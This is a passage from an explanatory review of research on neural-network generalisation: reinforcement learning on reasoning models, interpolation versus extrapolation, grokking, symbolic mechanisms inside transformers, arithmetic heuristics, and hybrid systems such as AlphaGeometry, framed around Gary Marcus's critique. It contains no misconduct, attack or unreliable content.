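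Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reconcile most of these findings. They trained a small model from scratch on word problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. Reinforcement learning on problems of the original length made the model more reliable, but it solved nothing that the base model couldn't solve in 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, extended what the model could solve, even to problems with 15 to 20. Training that began with much harder problems did not bring this benefit. The model also needed some earlier exposure to a setting before it could apply its skills there through reinforcement learning. It failed to do so when the setting made up 0.1 percent of the original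 training data or less, but 1 percent was enough.

So the two sides were largely studying different levels of difficulty. What the model practises also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practising combined tasks improves the separate skills too, but practising those skills separately may not be enough for combined tasks. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 percent on chains of four string operations. Adding a warm-up on worked examples of combined operations first raised this to 50 to 61 percent. Even successful training can leave gaps. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies a game in which the model combines given numbers to hit a target. The model generalised to more numbers and new forms of expression,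 but stayed weak on expressions with most of their operations on the right-hand side, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)).

On this evidence, reinforcement learning can add abilities a little beyond those a model already has, mostly by combining them. Defenders can reply that people learn in much the same way, and that many small extensions could add up to a large one. Critics can answer that each extension needs a checkable answer and an occasional success to build on, and that really new problems often have neither. When a model stops succeeding on its own, it can be given worked solutions to learn from. In each round of training, Cai and colleagues gave their models 20 solutions from a teacher model, for problems at or just beyond the limit of what the models could do, and followed them with more reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the models solved on average 9.8 percentage points more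 problems within 256 attempts than the base models had. But the teacher had to know the solutions, so this doesn't show how a model would get beyond what anyone can teach it.

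## Is the line between interpolation and extrapolation real?

The claim that networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly requires a way to tell the two apart. One strict test is geometric. If each training example is a dot on a page and a rubber band is stretched around all the dots, the band and everything inside it form the *convex hull* of the examples. A new dot counts as interpolation if it lies within the hull and as extrapolation otherwise.

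A flat plot can show only two measurements per example, such as the numbers of apples and pears on a bill. With three, the dots are spread through space and the band becomes a tightly stretched skin around them. The definition applies to any number of measurements, although nobody can picture it beyond three. Even a small image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 measurements, one for the brightness of each pixel.

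### Almost every new case is outside the hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 measurements per example, a new case almost never falls within the convex hull of the training examples.

To be inside the hull, a new case must at least fall between the lowest and highest training values on every measurement. Take n training examples and one new case, all drawn independently from the same distribution. On any one measurement, the new value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 values. It falls outside the training range only if it comes first or last, so it falls inside with probability

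1 − 2 ÷ (n + 1) = (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

With 1,000 examples this is 999 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.998. If the measurements are independent of one another, the chance of falling inside the range on all d of them is that number to the power d:

| Measurements (d) | Chance of being within every range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.000000002 |

A picture of 100 × 100 pixels already has 10,000 measurements.

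The hull is smaller still. If the training dots are at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), a new dot at (9, 9) is within both ranges but well outside the triangle formed by the rubber band. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a ball, the hull contains most new points only if the number of examples exceeds roughly 2^(d/2) ÷ d, where d is the number of measurements per example. For 100 measurements, that is about 11 trillion examples.

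These figures overstate the problem for real pictures, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness and so are not independent. Balestriero and colleagues therefore tested real pictures, using a trained network that turns each one into 512 numbers. They picked some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, at least 90 percent of the test pictures fell within the hull of the training pictures. With 30, the share was 14 percent for handwritten digits and at most 1 percent for two collections of photographs.

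Networks recognise test pictures like these very well, so if extrapolation means leaving the hull, networks extrapolate constantly and often succeed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that this holds even when the test cases come from the training distribution.

Marcus's experiment with binary numbers leads to the same conclusion. Patterns of 0s and 1s are the corners of a cube (with four digits, a four-dimensional one), and no corner lies within the hull of the others. By the strict definition, a new even number that his network copied correctly counts as extrapolation just as much as an odd number that it got wrong. Marcus's training space does separate the two. The convex-hull result therefore rules out one reading of the critics' premise, but that reading does not explain their experiments. Balestriero and colleagues themselves ask for a better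 definition, one that correlates with how well a network generalises.

### Distance between learned features

A common reply is that we should look for interpolation in a network's features instead of in pixels. If a curved road joins two towns, every house along it is between the towns, measured by distance along the road. On a map, however, the hull of the two towns is the straight line that joins them, and most of the houses are off that line. A network's features might likewise follow a few curved paths through a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a new example could lie between training examples along a path but outside their hull.

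Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this idea on networks that recognised handwritten digits or small photographs. A second network, an *autoencoder*, learned to compress the activations of each network's last hidden layer, which had 128 units, into a few numbers and then rebuild them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the original accuracy, and the more accurate networks needed fewer. In this smaller space, nearly all the test pictures lay within the hull of the training pictures.

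There is reason to be careful with that result, because Balestriero and colleagues had already shown that reducing the number of dimensions in data can make extrapolation look like interpolation. They used eight standard methods to plot the corners of a many-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner of the cube lies outside the convex hull of the rest, but in the plots many appeared to lie among the others.

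With 16 numbers, about half the test pictures were inside the hull, and being inside had no reliable effect on whether the network got a picture right. But Bonnasse-Gahot also found that the closer a picture was to the nearest training picture, the more likely the network was to get it right. This was also true with the original 128 units, except for some distance measures in one group of networks that performed poorly.

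This lets the critics claim a difference of degree, with accuracy falling as cases get further from the training examples. But the networks were small, and the test pictures came from the same collections as the training pictures. The distance also depends on features the network learns, so nobody can tell which cases are far away until after training.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made a more radical objection to Marcus in 2018. He argued that no method extrapolates at all, and that apparent extrapolation is interpolation in a representation that makes the old and new cases look the same. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), who recount this objection in *Extrapolation in NLP*, answer with the example of Edmond Halley. In 1705, Halley used Newton's law of gravity to predict the return of a comet whose orbit took 75 years, twice as long as any that Newton knew. Dietterich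 could reply that the comet is like the planets when described by its position, its motion and the pull of the Sun.

Both views can be right. Halley's prediction was interpolation only for someone who already had Newton's description, and finding that description was the hard part. A network could also make an unfamiliar case resemble its training data by learning the right features, so the dispute depends on whether training finds them.

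### A parabola that turns into a straight line

The most common kind of hidden unit is the ReLU, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Its graph is flat up to a bend and then slopes. A network with one input adds up many such graphs, so its graph consists of straight pieces joined at bends. After the last bend, the graph stays straight however large the input gets.

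Suppose that such a network learns y = x² from examples between −1 and 1. Assume it does as well as anyone could hope, with evenly spaced bends that lie exactly on the curve and none outside the training range:

| Distance between bends | Largest error between −1 and 1 | Output at x = 10 (correct: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 14.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 18.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.000025 | 18.9 |

The curve has a slope of 2 at x = 1, so the network's continuation approaches the line 2x − 1, which gives 19 at x = 10. Adding units and examples reduces the error inside the training range by a factor of 2,500, but the answer outside it is still far off. This is the simplest case of the critics' fourth premise, that more data does not help. The premise holds here only for more data from the same range. Examples between −20 and 20 would correct the answer at x = 10, though the network would still fail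 further out.

Real networks behave much like this. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained ReLU networks of various depths and widths and found that their predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range. It also proved that predictions approach a straight line for networks with one very wide hidden layer. The networks failed to continue squares, cosines and square roots, but they did continue straight-line relationships, provided the training data varied in every direction. When one input stayed constant throughout training, the errors were much larger, as Marcus would have predicted from his even-number experiment.

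How a network continues a pattern beyond its training range depends on its activation function. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proved that ReLU networks of any depth eventually continue in a straight line, and that networks of tanh units, whose graphs level off at both ends, settle at a constant value. Neither can continue a wave that repeats forever. *FAN* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that a transformer also failed to continue a sine wave beyond its training range, although it did reasonably well within it.

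### Repairs that build in the answer's shape

If a network fails because its units have the wrong shape, the designer can change the units. Ziyin and colleagues proposed one they call Snake, which outputs

x + sin²(ax) ÷ a

where a sets how quickly the wave repeats. A network of Snake units continued a sine wave well beyond its data, with the right frequency and a slightly wrong height.

This worked when the researchers chose a suitable value of *a*. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) found in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* that Snake networks failed when they had to learn *a* themselves. In the simplest test, a single Snake unit had to match the output of another Snake unit with *a* = 1, starting from a value between 0.7 and 1.3. It usually got stuck at a wrong value nearby, because a wrong frequency can fit a repeating wave better than all the frequencies just around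 it. Dong and colleagues had more success by combining sine and cosine units with ordinary ones in every layer but the last. Their network continued several kinds of wave beyond the training range.

Xu and colleagues give a more useful example, finding the shortest route on a map. A standard algorithm repeats one step for every town:

distance to town = smallest value, over its neighbours, of (distance to neighbour + length of connecting road)

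A network designed for maps usually adds up information from neighbouring towns. It then has to approximate taking the smallest value with ReLU units, and the approximation goes wrong outside the training range. When the designer builds in that step, the network only has to learn addition, which is a straight-line relationship. Such networks made much smaller errors on maps unlike those in training, including larger ones.

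Changing the input can also help a network extrapolate. When Xu and colleagues trained a network to predict how bodies move under gravity, it did poorly with unfamiliar masses and distances. They then gave it a precomputed quantity for each pair of bodies, the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. This added no information, but the network now only had to add up and scale these quantities, and it extrapolated better. Someone had to know Newton's law to choose that quantity, so in Chollet's terms, the designer supplied the skill as a prior.

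Sometimes the designer needs to know much less. If sentence A contradicts sentence B, then B contradicts A, whatever the sentences are about. Mitchell and colleagues tested a network that had learned to spot contradictions, and its accuracy fell from 85.9 to 78.1 percent when they swapped the sentences in each pair. After they built the symmetry into the network, swapping the sentences lowered its accuracy only from 85.7 to 85.2 percent. This helps with any pair of sentences, but only for one property of one relation.

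A repair for one regularity may also do little for a close relative. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?*, gave small transformers two repeating sequences to add, keeping only the last digit of each sum. For example, 1, 2, 3 repeated and 1, 2 repeated give 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5, and then the pattern starts again. In training, the sequences repeated every 4 to 14 digits. Liu and colleagues held out the pairs in which both lengths were between 8 and 11, so these were new combinations of familiar lengths from the middle of the range. They also tested lengths outside the range. These are the percentages of correct answers:

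| Model | Familiar pairs | Held-out pairs | Lengths outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.7 | 29.8 | 22.6 |
| Transformer with sine and cosine units | 89.5 | 41.7 | 19.4 |

The built-in waves helped somewhat with the held-out pairs and not at all outside the range. Packing the training lengths more densely, with fewer pairs held out, raised the plain transformer's score on held-out pairs to 56.5 percent but left its score outside the range at 22.7 percent. Increasing the number of layers from three to seven raised the two scores to 57.2 and 32.7 percent. The larger model's improvement on both kinds of new case counts against a strict version of the fourth premise, but the model was still far from learning the rule. Liu and colleagues didn't let the models write out intermediate steps, which might have made a large difference on a task of repeated small additions.

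The low score on held-out pairs is the more surprising one. Every length in those pairs had appeared in training and lay between other training lengths, yet the transformer did almost as badly on them as on lengths absent from training.

### Why every learner needs a bias

The parabola's points between −1 and 1, like Marcus's pairs of even numbers, fit more than one rule, so the example does not show a defect peculiar to networks. David Hume made the general point in 1739, when he argued that experience gives us no reason to infer anything about objects we have not experienced.

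The modern version is the *no-free-lunch theorem*. A function that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer has 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations. If a learner has seen the right answers for 100 of them, there are still 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to fill in the other 28. Half of these give "yes" for any particular unseen combination and half give "no", so every method of guessing gets 14 of the 28 right when averaged over all of them. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* (artint.info) says that learning from the data alone "is not possible".

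This doesn't make all learners equally good in practice, because real problems are not a random sample of all possible functions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit that structure well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes one such bias, towards simple functions, which lets networks do much better than chance when the true function is simple but makes them do worse on other functions. A preference for simplicity is not always enough, though, since continuing the parabola as a straight line is wrong but about as simple as a continuation can be.

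People also have strong biases, including a similar one. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) had 108 students learn how much an imaginary "Substance X" aroused the people who took it. In each of 200 trials, the students saw an amount between 30 and 70, guessed its effect and then saw the right answer. The relationship between amount and effect was a straight line, an exponential curve or a parabola. The students then guessed the effects of amounts between 0 and 100 without being told the answers.

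Outside the training range, the students followed the general shape of the curve, though with systematic errors, and they differed a lot from one another on the parabola. A learner who had only memorised examples would instead have repeated the answers from the edge of that range. DeLosh and colleagues compared four models of learning with the students' answers. The best-fitting model stored examples and continued them in a straight line. According to *Sampling Heuristics for Active Function Learning* (2023), people often extrapolate in a straight line even after learning that a relationship is curved.

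But this depends on how people see the data. *Data Availability and Function Extrapolation* compared people who saw the points one at a time with people who saw them all together on a chart. The second group could continue complicated curves. Someone who recognises the parabola can also write down x² and get 100 at x = 10, or at least ask whether the pattern is supposed to go on. People can often pick, from several biases, one that suits the problem, while a small ReLU network has only the bias that its units and training method give it.

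People need a bias too, so critics have to show that training on ordinary data does not give networks biases as widely useful as people's. That could be true of a network trained on one curve but false of a model trained on a large share of everything people have written, which contains many examples of how patterns continue.

### Which kinds of extrapolation survive

The convex hull cannot separate success from failure, and feature distances depend on the network. But four kinds of new case remain that researchers can define by comparing the test with the training examples. The examples come from experiments and arguments already described:

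| What is new | Training covers | The test requires |
|---|---|---|
| The combination | English to French, and French to German | English to German |
| The length | Problems with up to three operations | Problems with nine operations |
| The value of a variable | "A rose is a rose", "a tulip is a tulip" | Completing "a blicket is a" |
| The rule | Other tasks | Following a rule that training never used, given only a definition or a few examples |

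A number far outside the training range, such as x = 10 for the parabola, is new only in its value, but many real problems are new in several ways at once. For example, a long proof may combine familiar steps in a new order and also introduce an object nobody has defined before.

Whether a result refutes a critic depends on which kind of extrapolation the critic means. Marcus's argument was about new values, so success with new combinations does not refute it. A network that succeeds at one length may also still fail at a much greater one.

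New values are the hardest to define for a language model, because a value can be new in one encoding and familiar in another. For example, "blicket" is new as a whole word but familiar once it is split into fragments. Few outsiders can search a leading model's training data, so researchers who want to be sure that something is new usually have to invent it or train their own model.

A new rule is easier to follow when a definition states it, as with "schmister", than when the solver must infer it from a few examples. Many rules fit the same few examples, by the same reasoning as the no-free-lunch theorem, so such a puzzle has a right answer only because people tend to agree on which rule is the natural one. A model can do well on these puzzles only if its biases resemble people's.

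## Do these systems use rules and variables, inside the network or outside it?

A correct answer on a new case rarely shows, on its own, whether a network applied a rule or extrapolated from similar cases. Researchers can sometimes tell by examining the network's internal activity. One of their most complete explanations covers a small transformer that learned to add.

### Addition on a clock face

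On a clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Modular addition works the same way on a clock of any size. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on operations like this one, mostly with 97 numbers. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. They trained each network on part of the table of answers and tested it on the rest.

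In one run, the network trained on half the table for modular division. It learned that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but did hardly better than chance on the other half until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on the unseen entries then began to rise, and it was close to perfect after nearly a million steps. Power and colleagues named this late improvement *grokking*. If the run had been stopped at 50,000 steps, the network would have seemed able only to memorise.

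Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network learns when this happens. They reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition on a 113-hour clock from 30 percent of the possible pairs. The transformer converted the numbers to angles and added the angles.

On a dial with 113 marks, each step is 360 ÷ 113, or about 3.19 degrees. To add 100 and 50, we add their angles, 318.6 and 159.3 degrees. The sum is 477.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 117.9 degrees. That is the position of mark 37, which is the right answer because 150 − 113 = 37.

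The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and gets the cosine of the sum from a formula in school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Here that is 0.75 × (−0.94) − (−0.66) × 0.35 = −0.47, the cosine of 117.9 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 37, scores 1, but 38 scores 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. So the network uses five dials at once, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. On these dials, 37 scores 1 every time, while 38 scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. If all the dials count equally, the totals are 5 for 37 and about −2 for 38.

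Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account with several tests. A weighted sum of such cosines explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. When they replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with trigonometric formulas, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five dials from the output made the network's predictions much worse, and removing everything except the dials improved them. The removals are the most convincing evidence because they show that the network uses the dials, whereas a regular pattern in its activity could be an unused by-product.

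They also followed the dials through training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the dials, although its test results barely changed. After that, it lost the memorised answers and its test accuracy rose sharply. *Weight decay*, a common addition to training that keeps shrinking the weights, drove the change because the dials need smaller weights than a memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the network did not grok. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures.

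So gradient descent can find an exact procedure that nobody built in, though Chollet expects this to be rare. Marcus has accepted that a unit whose activation can take any value is a variable, and by that standard the network's angles are variables. But all 113 numbers had almost certainly appeared in training, so the test covered only new combinations of them, and a 114th symbol would have had no learned angle. Success also depended on the operation. In Power and colleagues' experiments, the network failed to generalise on x³ + xy² + y even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

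### Heads that copy whatever they find

Completing "a blicket is a" only requires copying a word from one place to another. In a transformer, *attention heads* do this kind of copying. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every position it can access. The better a key matches, the more of that position's content the head passes on. If three positions have match scores of 5, 1 and 1, their shares are e⁵, e¹ and e¹ divided by the total, or about 96, 2 and 2 percent. Nearly everything the head passes on comes from the first position, whatever content is there.

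*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that some attention heads, called *induction heads*, continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieving the token that followed it. If a text contains "blicket dax" and later "blicket" again, the head predicts "dax". It uses the same weights for every token, which answers part of Marcus's 1998 argument about words with separate weights.

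Copying a literal token is not enough for the patterns that Marcus played to infants. After "ga ti ga" and "li na li", someone who hears "wo fe" should expect "wo", though neither syllable has occurred before. Yang and colleagues gave problems like this, made from random English tokens, to Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. With two complete examples to go on, it got 95 percent right. They found three kinds of heads at work:

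1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* link the last item of each example to the earlier item that matches it. They pass on that item's position and mostly leave out its identity, so the second "ga" becomes something like "same as the first", or A.
2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern. The earlier examples ended in A, so this one should too.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* look up what A stands for in the current example and output "wo".

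To test this, Yang and colleagues made pairs of prompts in which the same token served as A in one and B in the other. When they copied the activity of particular heads from one run into the other, the model's output shifted towards the answer that the other rule required. They also tried switching heads off. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero when they started with the heads they had identified, but when they started with unrelated heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost all of them to get the same result.

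A model that works this way has variables and a rule that applies to them, but it still gets a very simple rule wrong one time in twenty. The transplants do not explain these errors, because they used only prompts the model had answered correctly. The variables may have been impure, since the first two kinds of heads also passed on some information about the particular tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that this impurity is why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

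### Variety in the training data

The transformer's design might explain why symbolic mechanisms emerge, since attention compares items and separates how an item is found from what it contains. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. They changed a network's internal code for the third item from A to B, or from B to A, and measured how often its answer switched to the one the other rule gives. A high *flip rate* on this test means that the network relies on an abstract code for the item's role.

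| What they varied | Less variety | Flip rate | More variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Number of different tokens | 100 | 5% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that appeared in only one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

In the experiment behind the last row, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could get the answer from the tokens without learning the rule. With 100 tokens, the networks took this shortcut. They passed the ordinary test but failed when Li and Webb swapped the tokens' roles, so nobody could have discovered the shortcut from the ordinary test scores. With a much larger set of tokens, the networks passed both tests.

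They then removed the features of the transformer that seemed relevant, one at a time, and finally used a plain network with no attention. Its flip rate was 100 percent in all five runs, although it needed about 40,000 training steps, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. On a second task, in which the network reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must answer "tall", the result again depended on variety rather than the network's design.

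These results are strong evidence against the view that training will not produce symbolic machinery unless somebody builds it in. They are weaker evidence about new values, because the test tokens came from the training vocabulary. Swapping the roles of these tokens tests the case Elman cared about, but not Marcus's case of an unfamiliar word like "blicket". Li and Webb's transformers also developed only the first of the three kinds of heads and applied the rule in another way. The experiments suggest that a network learns the rule quickly only when the shortcuts fail on its training data, and they may not fail on ordinary text.

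### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Shortcuts may work so well in arithmetic that models don't learn a general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four open language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. They found that the models relied on many hidden units, rather than a general procedure or a memorised table. Each unit responds to a narrow pattern and raises the scores of several possible answers. One unit, for example, responded to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180.

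A few such units can pick out a single answer. Suppose one favours results from 150 to 180, another favours even results, a third favours results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a fourth favours results from 140 to 160. Only 158, the right answer, satisfies all four. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

In Llama3-8B, about 1.5 percent of the units in each later layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on the problems they applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent. When the model gave a wrong answer, it had plenty of relevant units, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly too weak. The model is right only if this combined support is strongest for the right number, and nothing guarantees that it will be, unlike in a column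 sum, where each step guarantees the next.

These models represent each number up to several hundred as one token, so they do not receive the separate digits that column addition requires. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that process digits one at a time might work differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a more favorable conclusion about three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. The models represented each number by its size and its position in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and combined these much as the small clock network did. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns two numbers' positions in these cycles into the positions of their sum.

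The two accounts overlap, because a unit that favours even answers in effect uses a dial that repeats every 2. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the field still has no unified explanation. Resemblance to the clock method did not make the models reliable. They got 77, 81 and 98 percent right on sums of two numbers below 100, whereas the small network was almost perfect on its one task.

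The heuristics are abstract in at least one respect. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, as word problems and as Python code. A shared core of units performed the calculations in all three forms. When a model solved an addition or subtraction in one form and failed in another, copying those units' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97 percent of the failures. The copied activity already favoured the right answer, so this is weaker evidence than the figure implies. But it suggests that the model uses one set of heuristics, which different forms trigger more or less well.

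### A carry that is not quite a whole number

The carry seems to be the weak point in longer sums. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small model that reads numbers digit by digit, add three ten-digit numbers. The model wrote the answer from left to right, so it needed each carry before it had computed the digits that produce it.

In a shorter example, 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Together they add 14 ÷ 10 + 11 ÷ 100 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. The hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

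A person doing the sum on paper keeps the 1 and forgets the rest. Wen and colleagues found that the network's activity follows the continuous amount, such as 1.51. They propose that the network estimates this amount with some random noise and then rounds down. With the noise level that best fitted the errors, a standard deviation of 0.05, their formula gives:

| True amount | Correct carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
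|---|---|---|
| 1.51 | 1 | practically none |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.98 | 0 | 34% |

The model's mistakes clustered around amounts close to a whole number, though the fit was not perfect. The model got 86 percent of digits right, and accuracy rose to 96 percent when Wen and colleagues read the column sums from its internal activity and supplied the true carries themselves. So the model usually represented the column sums correctly, and more of its errors came from the carries than from the sums.

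This supports Chollet's complaint that networks approximate procedures that ought to be exact. The approximation is sensible and follows the right quantity, but it fails in predictable places, and a ten-digit sum gives it many chances to fail. Such approximation is not inevitable, however. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that developed an explicit internal code for the carry when trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. According to the paper, this is consistent with the research on heuristics, because the data used to train large models never forced them to carry systematically.

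### Putting the symbols outside

Writing down intermediate results keeps noise in the network from altering them. Once a model has written "carry 1", the 1 stays exactly 1, however uncertain the activity that produced it. A chain of thought therefore gives the network exact storage as well as extra steps. But the network still has to produce each symbol, so any line can contain a mistake.

A model can hand more of the work to a program. To add three ten-digit numbers, it can write one line of Python. An ordinary computer runs the line, and the software around the model puts the result back into the model's text. Running the program is plainly symbol manipulation, and the computer carries digits without error. But the model can still copy a digit wrongly or write a program for a different problem, and the computer will run that program as written.

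A proof checker such as Lean also catches errors in reasoning. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the network can guess and the checker will reject its bad guesses. But the network may not find a proof, and the formal statement may not mean what its author intended.

Two systems from Google DeepMind, announced in 2024, are clear hybrids of this sort. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a program that applies the rules of geometry. The program deduces everything it can from the known facts. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, and the program tries again. For example, to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, the language model might suggest marking D, the midpoint of BC. The program can then establish that triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side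 lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal.

The deduction program solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems without any suggestions, 18 with hand-written rules of thumb for adding points, and 25 with the language model. So the language model, which had learned from 100 million computer-generated examples and no human proofs, chose points better than the rules of thumb did. The hand-written deduction rules made sure that each step was valid.

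AlphaProof works on a wider range of mathematics. Its network proposes steps in Lean, a search program explores combinations of them, and Lean checks the results. The network then trains on the proofs that pass. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, after people had translated them into Lean by hand, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Their combined score was at silver-medal level, although AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, far longer than contestants get.

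These systems are good evidence that hybrids work. They do not show that the symbolic part is necessary, because a year later models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker.

### Does GPT-6 Astra vindicate Marcus?

AlphaGeometry's engineers decided where the symbols would go, but with newer models it is harder to tell who decided. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact descriptions made of logical rules and devised its own shorthand for them. One such rule might be that a key opens any door of the same colour. Colour works like a variable here because the rule also covers colours the model has not yet seen.

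Marcus found this behaviour vindicating, though he questioned how robust it is. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly ten years, "often to exceptional hostility", as gleem quotes him in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums. He had made a similar argument in 2025 about OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which can run programs as they work.

The opposing reading is that the network learned to write these symbols. Nobody gave it the rules of the games or a notation for them, so the success came from training a large network, as Marcus's opponents recommended. Research on internal mechanisms supports them. The 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* notes that some symbolic structure can form inside a transformer before anyone adds an explicitly symbolic part.

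An older reply to Marcus, *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, goes further and argues that people do not have clean world models either, only "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to the formal ideal when they work well. If that is right, the impure variables in Llama and the noisy carry in Qwen are no reason to think networks lack something people have. But people compensate for messy thinking by using pencil and paper, and a person who adds ten-digit numbers in columns seldom gets as many as one digit in seven wrong.

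Both readings are incomplete. People wrote Python, Lean and the software that connects them to the models, so some of the system was built by hand. But these tools contain no knowledge of any particular game, and the network has to decide what to write. Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI trained Astra specifically to write such descriptions.

The readings differ most over what they do to Marcus's original claims:

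| Claim | If a network that uses symbols is a hybrid | If learned symbols count as the network's own |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable reasoning needs rules and variables | Survives | Can survive, since the network may have learned them |
| Neural networks alone will not become general reasoners | Survives, but no longer applies to the leading models | Loses much of its support |
| Training will not produce symbolic machinery unless someone builds it in | Fails for simple rules | Fails for simple rules |
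| Networks handle unfamiliar cases unreliably | Open | Open |

Marcus can fairly say that he was right about what a reasoner needs. He was much less right about how AI would get it, because he doubted that the usual kinds of training would produce it. Counting Astra as a hybrid defends his claim about training but makes it much weaker. In 2018 that claim was a warning that the leading companies were taking the wrong approach. If their current products are all hybrids, it no longer implies that those companies will fail.

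Marcus's opponents also face a problem if they credit the network with everything. A model that needs Python to add reliably has not learned to add reliably, even if it has learned when to use Python. One could measure how much the outside symbols contribute by giving a model the same unfamiliar problems with the ability to run programs, without it, and with no written steps. To address Marcus's question about robustness, one could measure how often a model writes down a wrong rule and whether it detects that the next observation contradicts the rule.

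## Does performance survive new combinations, longer problems and changed wording?

Researchers can also test whether a network has learned a rule without examining its internals. They keep the task's rule the same, change something else and measure how far accuracy falls. Most of the well-known tests of this kind date from 2017 to 2025, and many of the networks that failed them are obsolete. Critics still cite the results, so it matters which failures have been overcome and how.

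### "Jump", "walk twice" and "jump twice"

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about John and Mary. They made up a small language called SCAN, with 13 words and 20,910 possible commands, and trained recurrent networks, the standard design for machine translation at the time, to turn commands into actions. "Jump left" means a left turn followed by a jump, and "walk twice" means two walks.

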